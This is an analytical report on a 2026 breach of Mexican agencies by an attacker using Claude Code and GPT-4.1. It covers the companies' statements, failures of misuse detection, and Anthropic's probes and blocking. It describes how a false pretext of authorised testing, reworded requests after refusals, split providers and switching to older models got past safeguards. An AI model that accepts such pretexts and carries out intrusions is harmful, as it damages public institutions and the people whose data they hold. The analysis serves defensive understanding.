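OpenAI's claim that its models refused requests is the hardest to accept. Gambit counted 2,597 structured reports from GPT-4.1, or eight to nine for each SAT server in the attacker's pipeline, so the model did not refuse the requests that produced them. Published accounts of Gambit's findings describe Claude's refusals in some detail but mention none by OpenAI's models. Nobody has published a count of failed requests, so OpenAI's models may have refused some, but for now the only evidence of this is OpenAI's own statement.

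The conflict was noticeable on the first day, in Bloomberg's story. A paragraph about the attacker turning to ChatGPT for advice leads directly into a quotation from Gambit's Curtis Simpson: "In total, it produced thousands of detailed reports". OpenAI's claim of refusal comes immediately afterwards. Outside that context, "it" is ambiguous, and both Engadget and VentureBeat used the quotation as if Simpson had been talking about Claude, which removed the contradiction with OpenAI's statement.

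Simpson was almost certainly talking about OpenAI's model, since the thousands of reports match the GPT-4.1 figure that Gambit published in April. TechNadu had also reported, when it covered Gambit's first findings, that the attacker passed stolen data to GPT-4.1 for analysis, so OpenAI's role was public well before the full technical report.

### The coverage in March

Engadget, VentureBeat and Knobloch took Anthropic's response from Bloomberg's story. According to VPNCentral, Dark Reading also relied on Bloomberg for the news that Anthropic had banned the accounts. These articles therefore don't independently confirm Anthropic's statement. That is no reason to doubt that Anthropic made it, but no later reporter is known to have got an answer about when the bans took place or how many there were.

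Some of the retellings also introduced errors. Engadget wrote that Gambit had suggested a possible link to a foreign government, but Gambit's researchers had told Bloomberg that they did not believe there was one. As late as 6 March, *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) attributed the findings to Gambit and treated them as allegations. Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the attack when Dark Reading published its article.

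Engadget connected the case with Anthropic's recent decision to drop a pledge never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The connection is loose, because the pledge concerned training new models and the attacker had misused models already on sale. Still, the decision may have affected how people received the company's assurances that week.

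### OpenAI's second statement

After Dragos published its report on the Monterrey water utility on 6 May, an OpenAI spokesperson gave Infosecurity Magazine a new statement for *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026). OpenAI said it was aware of the campaign against Mexican agencies, which it described as "carried out using non-OpenAI models". It said it was also aware that the attacker had used the GPT-4.1 API "in parallel" for the "analysis and summarization of content gathered from the compromised systems".

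The spokesperson called such large-scale analysis "inherently dual use", because it can also help with legitimate security work and with responding to a break-in. OpenAI repeated that it had banned the accounts. The statement, as Infosecurity Magazine reported it, did not include the claim that OpenAI's tools had refused.

In February OpenAI mentioned only attempts and refusals, but in May it confirmed that the attacker had successfully used its model on stolen material. It neither confirmed nor disputed Gambit's count of 2,597 reports. The main disagreement between OpenAI and Gambit over what GPT-4.1 did is therefore much smaller than it looked in February.

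OpenAI isn't known to have explained how its two statements fit together. The most natural inference is that they concern different requests. OpenAI may have meant that its models refused direct requests for help with hacking, and may have left out the bulk analysis because it never classed that as a prohibited request. The February statement would then be literally true but badly misleading, since it omitted the attacker's main use of the model. Even this charitable reading seems to conflict with what Gambit told Bloomberg, which was that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the chances of detection. If so, at least some of the direct requests seem to have succeeded.

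OpenAI may also not have found the API traffic by 25 February. It had little time to look, and under its 30-day limit any unflagged requests from before 26 January would have disappeared from its ordinary logs. But Gambit had been in contact with OpenAI and already knew about GPT-4.1, so it would be strange if nobody had mentioned the API.

A more mundane possibility is that OpenAI answered a reporter's question quickly and incorrectly, by describing how its models are supposed to behave. The first explanation best fits the wording in May, because "dual use" is what a company would call requests that its rules had not clearly prohibited. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many requests from these accounts its models refused and how many they answered.

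The dual-use argument has some force, because a security team cleaning up after a break-in also wants to know what each server does, what data it holds and what someone could reach from it. GPT-4.1 was no better placed than Claude to check whether the user had permission. The argument reasonably explains why the model complied, but it can't support a claim that the model refused.

OpenAI's phrase "in parallel" also makes GPT-4.1's role sound more separate from the hacking than it was. Claude did the hands-on hacking, but the attacker gave it GPT-4.1's reports, which helped determine where the hacking went next.

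Anthropic isn't known to have commented publicly on the case in May. Infosecurity Magazine had asked it for comment but published no reply, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) covered the same Dragos report without a statement from either company. Anthropic's only known statement on the case is from February and predates both Gambit's count of 5,317 commands and Dragos's finding that Claude had picked out a server connected to the waterworks' industrial equipment.

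### Whether the bans ended the campaign

The dates suggest that the bans came after the recorded break-ins had ended. Gambit's records stop in mid-February, Dragos says Gambit recovered them in late February, and Anthropic said it investigated in response to Gambit.

The weakness in this reasoning is that the attack may have continued after the records end. If Gambit copied the files in mid-February, they would stop there even if the attacker carried on for another week. Dragos gives a later date for the recovery, which leaves several days without recorded activity and looks more like a real stop, or at least a pause. Either company could make it much easier to choose between these possibilities by publishing the dates of its first ban and the attacker's last request.

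Anthropic could also conceivably have ended the campaign by closing an account in mid-February, before hearing from Gambit. No source reports this, and it fits poorly with how Anthropic's representative described the investigation.

A ban would presumably have slowed the attacker a good deal, but it would not necessarily have prevented further break-ins. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Gambit found that the attacker had gained initial access to several of the victims manually, without relying on AI. A ban also would not have removed the hidden software or taken back the stolen passwords. Simpson estimated in Gambit's first blog post, quoted by Live Science, that recovery would take "weeks to months".

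There are signs of similar activity after the February statements. Unit 42 investigated an intrusion in April 2026 that was part of a campaign against a Mexican transport organisation, federal ministries, and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers renewed security certificates for their infrastructure on 20 April and 19 June. One of their servers hosted NextChat, an open-source interface for using several companies' AI models.

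Unit 42 cited Gambit's case but didn't say the same attacker was responsible for both intrusions, and it didn't identify which models the attackers had reached through NextChat. The April intrusion therefore doesn't prove that anyone returned to Claude or GPT-4.1 after losing an account. If the attackers were the people behind the earlier breach, they were using commercial AI models again within about two months of the bans.

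### What remains undisclosed

Several basic facts are missing from both companies' known statements:

- When the company first noticed the attacker, and whether any automated system had flagged the accounts before Gambit got in touch. OpenAI said it had "identified" the attempts but gave no date.
- How many accounts it banned.
- When it banned them. OpenAI mentioned bans in both February and May, and it is unclear whether these were the same accounts or whether it had found more in between.
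- Whether it warned the Mexican institutions.
- Whether it shared information with the other company, although the attacker was passing one model's output to the other.

After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations as appropriate. It is not known to have said the same about the Mexican hack. It may have notified the institutions privately, and it could reasonably have kept quiet about that while they were still repairing their systems. Gambit held back its technical report until April for much the same reason.

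It is unclear from the Mexican institutions' replies whether anyone had warned them. SAT and the Monterrey water utility had not commented in the version of Bloomberg's story that Claims Journal reprinted, but both commented in an updated version. SAT said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The utility said it had not detected any intrusions or major vulnerabilities in the second half of 2025.

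Neither reply is strong evidence against a breach. The attacker had stolen working SAT credentials, and a login with an employee's password can look like the employee's own in an access log. The attacker had also wanted to delete logs. The utility's answer covers the wrong period, since Dragos dates that break-in to January 2026. If the AI companies had shared what they knew, SAT could have checked more than its own logs. Claude Code's records in particular could have shown which commands the attacker ran and when. Nothing in SAT's answer suggests that it had received such information, but it might have left that out of a short reply to a reporter.

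Neither company appears to have published its own account of the case. In April, VPNCentral's writer looked on both companies' websites for a post that directly addressed it and found none. The first Anthropic threat report that could have covered the breach came out in September, since the previous one on the company's own list appeared in November 2025. The September report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but its section on hacking contains no Mexican government case.

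Anthropic presented the cases in that report as examples of the most notable and novel activity it had found, not as a complete list. Its omission of the Mexican case is still surprising, given the number of records and institutions involved. Gambit's role in finding the attacker doesn't explain the omission, because Anthropic included a Russian influence operation that it had first identified after a tip from outside researchers. Perhaps Anthropic thought Gambit had already covered the Mexican case in enough detail. Readers also can't tell how many other cases were left out. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the report has no overall figures for the scale of the misuse that Anthropic detects.

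OpenAI also has an established practice of publishing such cases. In October 2024, it described banning accounts that appeared to belong to CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and a record of attacks on industrial equipment, including water systems, and explained what the users had asked its models to do (OpenAI, 2024). Its only known public statements on the Mexican breach are the email to Bloomberg and the statement to Infosecurity Magazine.

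## Why detection did not stop the campaign

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an account of what its defences detected in the Mexican case, when they detected it, and why the attacker kept access. OpenAI released a threat report on 25 February 2026, the day of Bloomberg's story, but its case studies covered scams and influence operations. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Anthropic left the case out of its September report. Anyone explaining the failure must therefore infer its causes from the attacker's files, a few short statements and what the companies have written about similar attackers.

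Even the type of failure is uncertain. Anthropic's systems may have raised no alarm, or they may have flagged the attacker's conversations without anyone acting in time. Anthropic may also have closed one account while the attacker carried on with another. A company representative said Anthropic had looked into Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned accounts. Bloomberg's story gives no date for the bans and mentions no earlier alarm, so it rules out none of these possibilities.

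The table grades the main explanations by strength of evidence. "Documented" means that the attacker's files or a company's own statement show that it happened in this case, though it may still be a weak explanation. "Likely" means that it fits the known facts, and "speculative" means that it has little or no direct evidence.

| Possible explanation | Grade | How much it would explain |
|---|---|---|
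| The attack looked like authorised testing | Documented as the reason Claude complied, likely as a reason monitoring missed it | A lot at the start, less once the attacker was copying whole databases |
| The pattern was visible only across sessions | Speculative | Probably little, because single sessions contained so much |
| False alarms made quick bans impractical | Likely | Hesitation over one flag, but not over dozens |
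| Refusals did not lead to timely action on the account | Likely | Potentially the most, since Claude objected so early |
| Data analysis through the API looked like business use | Likely | Much of what happened at OpenAI |
| Each company saw only part of the operation | Documented | Something at OpenAI, little at Anthropic |
| Review was slower than the agent | Likely | The first thefts, but not seven weeks of them |
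| The attacker wrote in Spanish | Speculative | Unknown |
| The companies deleted data too soon | Speculative | Probably very little |

### The claim of authorised testing

Gambit's transcripts show how a false story about authorised testing helped the attacker get Claude to cooperate. It is less certain that the story also misled Anthropic's monitoring, but Anthropic described a similar effect in the case of the Chinese espionage group of September 2025. Those operators pretended to work for security firms, and Anthropic wrote that this allowed them to "fly under the radar for long enough to launch their campaign".

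The same story could plausibly work on both the model and the monitoring, because Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude and presumably read much the same text as the model answering the user. If that text contains a convincing explanation for the hacking, neither the model nor the classifiers can check it with the network's owner.

The attacker's tools would not have settled whether this was an attack or a legitimate security test. Dragos found that the 17,000-line toolkit Claude wrote had 49 modules, which used publicly available techniques for jobs ranging from mapping a network to getting into its databases. Claude gave the toolkit a name that included the words "APEX PREDATOR", but legitimate testing tools can have menacing names too.

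The campaign looked less like authorized security testing as it went on. A tester and a client normally agree in writing on which systems the tester may touch, and the tester can prove that a database is exposed by copying a few rows. This attacker went after a tax authority, several state governments and a water utility, and copied millions of records. It is hard to imagine a contract that would cover all of that. The pretext of testing probably explains why the first sessions passed as legitimate, but it does not explain well why the campaign was still running in its sixth week.

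### What the session totals could reveal

Gambit's totals of 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands across 34 sessions give a rough idea of what Anthropic could have noticed. An average session contained 32 prompts and about 156 commands, or about five commands per prompt. Over seven weeks, this comes to about five sessions a week and 22 prompts a day.

A programmer using a coding agent for ordinary work could easily match those figures, so volume alone would not have distinguished the attacker. Five commands per prompt shows that Claude was acting and not just giving advice, but Claude Code is designed to do that.

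Knowing which product an account used wouldn't have helped much either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, and those who had used only the chat interface or the API were about as risky as the Claude Code users.

Averages hide bursts of activity, such as the eight revisions of one script in seven minutes. The count of 5,317 commands may also greatly understate the activity, because a single command can start a program that contacts hundreds of machines.

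The content of the sessions would have revealed much more. A common explanation for such failures is that each request looks harmless and the pattern appears only when someone compares many sessions. This fits the espionage group well, because its operators gave small tasks to separate instances of Claude, but it fits the Mexican attacker less well. Within 32 prompts and 156 commands, Claude could have found a weakness in a government server, exploited it and started looking for data. Comparing sessions would also have shown how many institutions were involved, which is strong evidence against an honest test, but a reviewer might not have needed that evidence.

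Perhaps Anthropic's detectors were built around the wrong features. Guru and colleagues found that the type and amount of the highest-risk attackers' activity often looked ordinary. The median account used 16 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods. The espionage group used 30, but several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had Claude chain the steps together with little supervision. In June 2026, more than three months after the Mexican campaign, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still developing ways to detect that kind of behaviour.

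Attackers like the one who hacked the Mexican government were also uncommon among the accounts Anthropic had caught. Only 54 of the 832 users used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, whereas 560 used it to develop malware. A detector built from past cases would have had many examples of malware development but few of live break-ins. But the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic found and could describe in detail, so live break-ins may be rare in it partly because Anthropic was bad at noticing them.

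### Why the espionage group was easier to notice

Anthropic found the espionage group on its own, so its monitoring could catch a large hacking operation at least some of the time. But that group worked much faster than the Mexican attacker, making several requests per second at its peak. At two per second, the Mexican attacker's 5,317 commands would have taken about 45 minutes instead of seven weeks. Requests and commands aren't quite the same unit, but the difference in speed is too large for that to matter.

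Anthropic attributed the detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack, which more likely meant its intensity than its duration. The Mexican hack lasted seven weeks, so a system that reacted to duration should have caught that attacker too.

Anthropic also noticed a large mismatch between the data going into Claude and the text coming out, which indicated that Claude was analysing stolen information. In the Mexican case, GPT-4.1 did much of the bulk analysis, so Anthropic may have had less evidence of this kind. That is speculative, and nothing suggests that the attacker divided the work to limit this evidence.

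The Mexican breach came to light because the attacker carelessly left long conversations with Claude where Gambit's researchers could find them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) noted that every operation it covered had been exposed by the attackers' own security mistakes or by an AI company's monitoring. A more careful attacker working at the same unremarkable pace might have remained unknown for much longer.

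### The problem of false alarms

Neither company has published how often its hacking detectors are right, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose users run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |
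| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,090 | about 998,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8%. Harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If each session belonged to a different user and the company banned everyone it flagged, it would ban 11 innocent people for every attacker. An analyst who spent 20 minutes on each flag would need about nine working weeks to check them all.

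To make half of the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.009%. It could do this by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then presumably miss more attackers.

In theory, looking at whole accounts helps. An innocent user with 34 sessions would have about a 3% chance of at least one false flag but only about a 0.05% chance of two or more. The same detector would flag about 31 of an attacker's 34 sessions.

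This calculation assumes that the errors are random, which they would not be. A professional tester does suspicious-looking work every week and could trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. Counting flags would therefore separate attackers from the general public much better than from testers, and the Mexican attacker was pretending to be a tester.

False alarms probably made both companies reluctant to act on a single flag. They are a less convincing excuse for missing dozens of sessions, because an account with that many flags would be near the top of any sensible review queue, even if its owner turned out to be honest.

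### Whether the first refusals should have led to a ban

If SOCRadar's timing is right, Claude first refused about 40 minutes before the attacker was running commands on a live government server, so a very quick ban could have prevented even the first break-in.

A refusal stops one request, but it doesn't necessarily alert staff or count against the account. Neither company appears to have said whether repeated refusals triggered a review at the time. According to the records, the attacker kept using Claude for weeks while it continued to refuse some requests, so the refusals probably led either to no review or to one that came too late.

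The case for an early ban rests on how specific Claude's objection was. Claude had pointed out that the user wanted to delete logs and hide the command history, which is very different from misreading a harmless question about network security. A ban at that point would have lost Anthropic one customer and might have protected hundreds of millions of records. A reader commenting on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (2026) argued more generally that controls have to extend beyond "prompt-level guardrails" and include better ways of detecting misuse.

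OpenAI's February statement arguably exposes it to the same criticism. If its tools refused the attacker's prohibited requests, as the company said, OpenAI had warnings too. They may have involved a different account from the one that produced the 2,597 reports, or come too late to matter, but OpenAI hasn't given the dates that would show this.

The main objection to strict enforcement is that it would shut out legitimate security testers. They work on the same flaws as attackers and presumably run into some of the same refusals. Students might be refused even more often because they have less practice explaining what they are doing and why. Anthropic has argued that the abilities attackers misuse are also crucial for defence. According to Guru and colleagues, it later began sending riskier dual-use work through a verification programme so that defenders could continue it. This suggests that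 Anthropic thought blanket bans would hinder defenders too much.

It is hard to estimate how many innocent people a stricter policy would affect. Anthropic reversed only about 3% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2025, but those bans were not limited to hacking, and most banned users did not appeal.

Anthropic had milder options than an automatic ban after one refusal, which would be a bad rule. It could have stopped Claude Code from running commands on outside systems until the user had shown permission to test them. This might have delayed an honest tester by a day, since testers usually have a signed agreement. Someone would have had to check the document with the owner of the systems, because this attacker built a program for forging official tax certificates and could surely have forged a letter.

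The user asked for help that included destroying evidence, Claude refused, and the user then continued the same project against a national tax authority under a new description. That sequence was more suspicious than any single refusal, because few honest users would produce it. A quick human review would have been reasonable even without an immediate ban.

### The server data sent to OpenAI

The traffic OpenAI received probably looked much like that of an ordinary business application. A company documenting its own servers might also send data in a regular format and get back structured reports, and 2,597 reports is a small number for a business customer.

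Check Point Research made a similar point about EvilTokens, a phishing service sold to criminals. Its operators used an OpenAI model only to translate stolen emails, a task that looks innocuous to the provider.

This explanation fits the data the attacker sent better than the reports GPT-4.1 returned. According to Gambit's Curtis Simpson, the reports included the next targets to attack and the credentials to use. An IT department documenting its own network would more likely want to know which passwords to change. A classifier that read the reports should have had good evidence of an attack, unless Simpson's description was more dramatic than the reports themselves. Gambit could help settle this by publishing redacted copies of a few reports.

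A simpler possibility is that OpenAI was not checking GPT-4.1 for signs of hacking as closely as its newer models. This is speculative, because OpenAI hasn't said whether the monitoring it described in December 2025 covered GPT-4.1.

### Two partial views of one operation

The division of work between the two models is well documented, and OpenAI had described the difficulty this creates for investigators before the campaign began. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, said that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how an attacker uses a particular model when several are involved. On the day the Mexican case became public, OpenAI again warned that malicious activity is not always limited to one AI model, citing a Chinese influence operator as an example.

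Anthropic could see much more of the Mexican operation than OpenAI could. Claude did the hands-on work, and Live Science reported that the attacker also fed it GPT-4.1's reports, so Anthropic probably received much of OpenAI's part of the operation too. OpenAI may have received little more than server data and the instructions for analysing it. The division of the work between two companies is therefore a poor excuse for Anthropic's failure to stop the campaign, though a reasonable one for OpenAI's.

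Better information sharing could have helped only after one of the companies became suspicious. If Anthropic had identified the attack on the tax authority in January, for example, it could have told OpenAI which organisation's servers to look for. OpenAI would then have had a reason to examine traffic that looked routine on its own.

### The speed of the attack

Some of the companies' checks ran only after a conversation had ended, and Claude could do a lot of damage before then. According to Dragos, the attacker's software for controlling hacked machines went from basic to professional within two days. Claude picked out the water utility's industrial gateway within hours of getting access to the office network.

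Anthropic's report on the espionage group describes Claude spending two to six hours getting into a database, extracting its contents and sorting the results, while the human operator spent five to twenty minutes on review and approval. An investigator who read that conversation the next morning would have been too late to protect the database.

Criminals can move quickly without this much automation. A 2026 report by the security company CrowdStrike, cited by VentureBeat, found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first hacked machine to another. A review that takes a day is slow by that standard.

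But slow review can't explain the full length of the Mexican campaign. Trend Micro, describing what looks like the same campaign, counted six government bodies compromised by 4 January, eight days after the first intrusion. A week-long review would have been too late for several of those victims, but it would have cut off the attacker's access to Claude about six weeks early. If Anthropic had received a usable alarm on the first day and taken ten days to investigate, as it did in the espionage case, it could have removed the attacker by about 6 January.

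### Spanish prompts and data retention

The attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish, according to Claims Journal. One of Schneier's readers suggested that using a language other than English could be an easy way past the safeguards, but said they had seen no research on this. There is no public evidence that language made a difference in this case.

The limited evidence points slightly against the idea that using Spanish made the campaign harder to detect. Claude recognised the instructions about deleting logs as a warning sign, even though the hacker reportedly wrote in Spanish. Spanish is also one of the world's most widely used languages, so both companies would have had plenty of text for training and testing. Anthropic has since described catching French-, Russian- and Chinese-speaking hackers, although it didn't always say which language they used with Claude. The classifiers could still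 have been less accurate in Spanish than in English. Anthropic and OpenAI could show whether they were by publishing detection rates for each language.

There is no evidence that data-retention terms mattered either. Under a 30-day limit, a classifier can still read conversations as they happen, and reviewers can still see the previous month of activity, which by the end of the campaign would have covered well over half of it. After Gambit's tip, deletion could have made the campaign's first weeks harder to reconstruct, but that does not explain the missed detection. A zero-retention agreement would have been a more serious obstacle, but the attacker probably didn't have one.

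### Unpatched systems and weak passwords

One could also see the agencies' own security as the main failure. They had so many outdated systems, known flaws and readable passwords that an attacker without AI could have got in, though probably more slowly.

Dragos reached a similar conclusion about security more broadly, warning that organisations without basic protections face a greater risk because AI can quickly turn known techniques into attacks on weak logins and default passwords. Anthropic wrote in September that none of the hacking operations in its latest report had depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it moves attention away from Claude. Dragos has a commercial interest in selling industrial security, but not in protecting Claude's reputation.

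VentureBeat argued that the breach "isn't just a Claude problem" and compared it with a campaign in which Russian-speaking hackers used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries through exposed management pages and weak passwords. Gambit recovered more than 400 attack scripts from the Mexican campaign and reported hidden software across 20 agencies in Jalisco, so VentureBeat went too far in claiming that the attackers wrote prompts and no malware.

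The Monterrey water utility is the closest thing to a test of the argument, because SOCRadar credited better patching and stricter password handling with limiting the damage there. This is good evidence that ordinary precautions still work, but it is only one case. The attacker was mainly looking for government identities, and might have been less interested in a water utility than in the tax authority even if their security had been equally poor.

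The agencies apparently neither prevented the attack nor detected it. Detection may have been harder than the amount of stolen data suggests. Spread over seven weeks, 150 gigabytes is about three gigabytes a day, which could easily go unnoticed in a large institution's normal traffic. Stolen passwords make an intruder look like an employee, and CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of the attacks it detected in 2025, up from 51% in 2020. Check Point Research also said that commands run by AI look enough like skilled human work to get past current security controls.

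The agencies' old systems and weak passwords best explain how the attacker got in and reached so much data, but not why two AI companies went on serving the attacker for weeks. Replacing unsupported systems across nine public bodies could take years, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI can close an account in minutes once it knows which one. But a ban only cuts off one company's models, and patching a server also protects it from attackers who use another model or none.

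## Changes to Anthropic's safeguards from February 2026

When Bloomberg asked about the Mexican hack, Anthropic's representative named only one new safeguard, a set of probes in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released that model on 5 February, 40 days after the first recorded intrusion and about ten days before the recorded activity stopped. The company tightened its rules for hacking-related work several more times in 2026, but it isn't known to have linked any of those changes to the Mexican hack.

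| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on hacking-related requests | Who could get more access | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Probes in Opus 4.6 | Flags for staff, with blocking as a future option | Not applicable | The model's stronger hacking skills; cited again when asked about Mexico |
| By 6 April | Blocks in Claude Code | An error message instead of an answer | Unclear | Its usage policy |
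| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | No public access to the model | Partners in Project Glasswing | A head start for defenders |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Automatic blocks on prohibited and high-risk requests | Verified professionals, for dual-use work | Practice for a wider release of similar models |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Extra blocks; some flagged requests go to a weaker model | Users of Mythos 5 | The model's powerful capabilities |
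| 6 October | Three tiers of verified access | Fewer blocks, depending on the tier | Verified people and organisations | Wider access for defenders |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The October tiers, extended to Mythos 5.2 | Verified people and organisations | As in October |

### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to produce the next token and then discards. A probe is a small formula that takes some of these numbers and estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

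score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the function that does the conversion.

Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low, so researchers don't need to know in advance which activations matter. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used about 70,000 prompts written by Claude, half of them seeking help with biological weapons and half harmless. The researchers rewrote some as jailbreaks and translated others into different languages.

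The probe then has to combine the scores of many tokens. If it takes a plain average over a long prompt, a short dangerous passage hardly changes the result, and a probe that did this performed worse than the smallest text classifier in the study. A running average that gives half its weight to the newest token did better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three tokens score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from zero, the running average goes to 0.05, 0.48 and 0.29, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't fire. If the 0.9 is instead followed by two more scores of 0.9, the average rises to 0.69 and then 0.79, and the probe fires. This is useful for a coding agent, because a Claude Code session can contain hours of ordinary-looking work around a few damaging commands.

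Text classifiers need much more computation than linear probes because a second model has to read the conversation. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased computation by about 25%. A linear probe adds almost none because it uses activations the main model has already calculated. The better probes performed about as well as a text classifier 2% of the main model's size. Their main advantage is therefore that they need little enough computation for a company to run them on every conversation.

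Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argued that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers, and that probes and text classifiers catch different things. The 2025 study was more cautious about the first point. It had not tested the probes against people trying to fool them, and it warned that probes might do worse in such a test because they depend on the model that the attacker is manipulating.

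*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does report a test of that kind, on a two-stage system. A probe screens every exchange. If it fires, the system passes the exchange to a stronger check, which combines a probe with a text classifier and makes the final decision on whether to refuse. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to bypass the system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous version.

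These results all concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's posts on Opus 4.6 give no catch rate or false-alarm rate for hacking, which is probably a harder case because so much security work can be used for both defence and attack. If Claude had accepted the Mexican attacker's story about authorised testing, its activations might have reflected that, or they might have shown some suspicion that didn't appear in its answers. The weapons research doesn't show which is more likely.

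Even a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would leave a lot of work for people. In the earlier invented example of a million sessions with 100 malicious ones, halving the rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would raise the share of correct flags from about 8% to about 15%.

### What the Opus 4.6 probes did

Anthropic built six probes to track different forms of hacking-related misuse of Opus 4.6. In a post on the day of the release, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described them as a new layer of detection for the staff who investigate misuse. The post said Anthropic was changing its enforcement procedures to use the probes and "may institute real-time intervention", including blocking traffic. At launch, the probes therefore seem to have flagged possible misuse for staff to investigate without blocking the model's answers.

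Three weeks later, the representative claimed that the probes could disrupt misuse, which is somewhat stronger unless "disrupt" meant banning accounts after a review. Earlier, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) had correctly presented blocking as a possibility, but a day later Fortune (2026) described the ability to block traffic as part of an expansion already under way.

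Anthropic said it added the probes because the new model was so good at security work. Carlini and colleagues had used it to find more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a score of nearly 100% on one standard set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track progress. The company promised better monitoring for misuse, although its policy on dangerous capabilities didn't require this because it set no formal threshold for hacking.

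Anthropic also tested how often its models refused malicious requests in Claude Code, with and without the extra instructions that the product normally adds.

| Model | Malicious requests refused by the model alone | Refused with the extra instructions | Dual-use and harmless requests completed with the extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
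| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1% | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% | 96.7% | 86.1% |

With the extra instructions, Opus 4.6 complied with about 2 of 490 malicious requests and Opus 4.5 with about 13. That is an improvement, but the test repeated 49 prompts ten times each and did not include a user who spends 40 minutes changing the story until the model complies.

The last column also gives reason to doubt that better scores would have prevented the Mexican breach. The dual-use tasks included mapping networks, testing websites for weaknesses and analysing data from a penetration test, and Anthropic counted Claude's help with them as a success. The attacker claimed to be doing this kind of work.

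### Whether the Mexican case prompted the probes

The Mexican hack almost certainly didn't influence the design of the probes for Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, and Dragos says Gambit recovered the attacker's files in late February. Anthropic could have known about the campaign before the release only if it had noticed it independently, and there is no sign that it did. Its researchers had been working on probes since 2025 and had already tried them on real traffic to detect weapons-related misuse. In the system card, Anthropic mentioned the extortion case of August 2025 and the espionage campaign of that autumn as recent examples of misuse, and these are much more likely to have influenced the design.

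The probes could in theory have detected the end of the campaign. Anthropic hasn't named the Claude model the attacker used, but someone already logged in to Claude Code could have switched to Opus 4.6 during the last ten days. Anthropic could test whether the probes would have fired by running Opus 4.6 on the conversations that Gambit recovered and recording how early in the first session a probe fires. It isn't known to have published such a test.

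Older Claude models remained available, and Anthropic isn't known to have trained probes for them. A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model, so each older model would have needed new probes. The security researcher Helton reproduced an error message that Claude Code showed after blocking a request in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. It suggested that a user who kept seeing the message try switching to a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025.

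Anthropic presumably meant this advice to help honest users whose requests were blocked by mistake. But it makes sense only if the older model had weaker blocks or none, and a dishonest user could follow it too. An older model is less capable, but it may still be capable enough for an attack, since the extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report carried out their attacks with the Claude models of that time.

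### Blocking in Claude Code from April

Real-time blocking began within about two months. On 6 April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had suddenly started blocking work on exploits and vulnerability analysis that it had allowed a few days earlier. One researcher, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. Others soon reported similar problems, including with prompts that were not obviously risky.

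These complaints came ten days before Opus 4.7, the model with which Anthropic officially introduced automatic blocking. Anthropic had apparently already turned on some blocks for existing models. It had warned in February that blocking would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", so it must have expected complaints, but the timing evidently surprised the researchers.

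A block at this stage also differed from account enforcement. The message Helton received invited the user to edit the last request or start a new session, and mentioned no penalty. That is considerate towards someone who has triggered a false alarm, but it would have done little to discourage the Mexican attacker. Anthropic may have counted repeated blocks against an account without telling the user.

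### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

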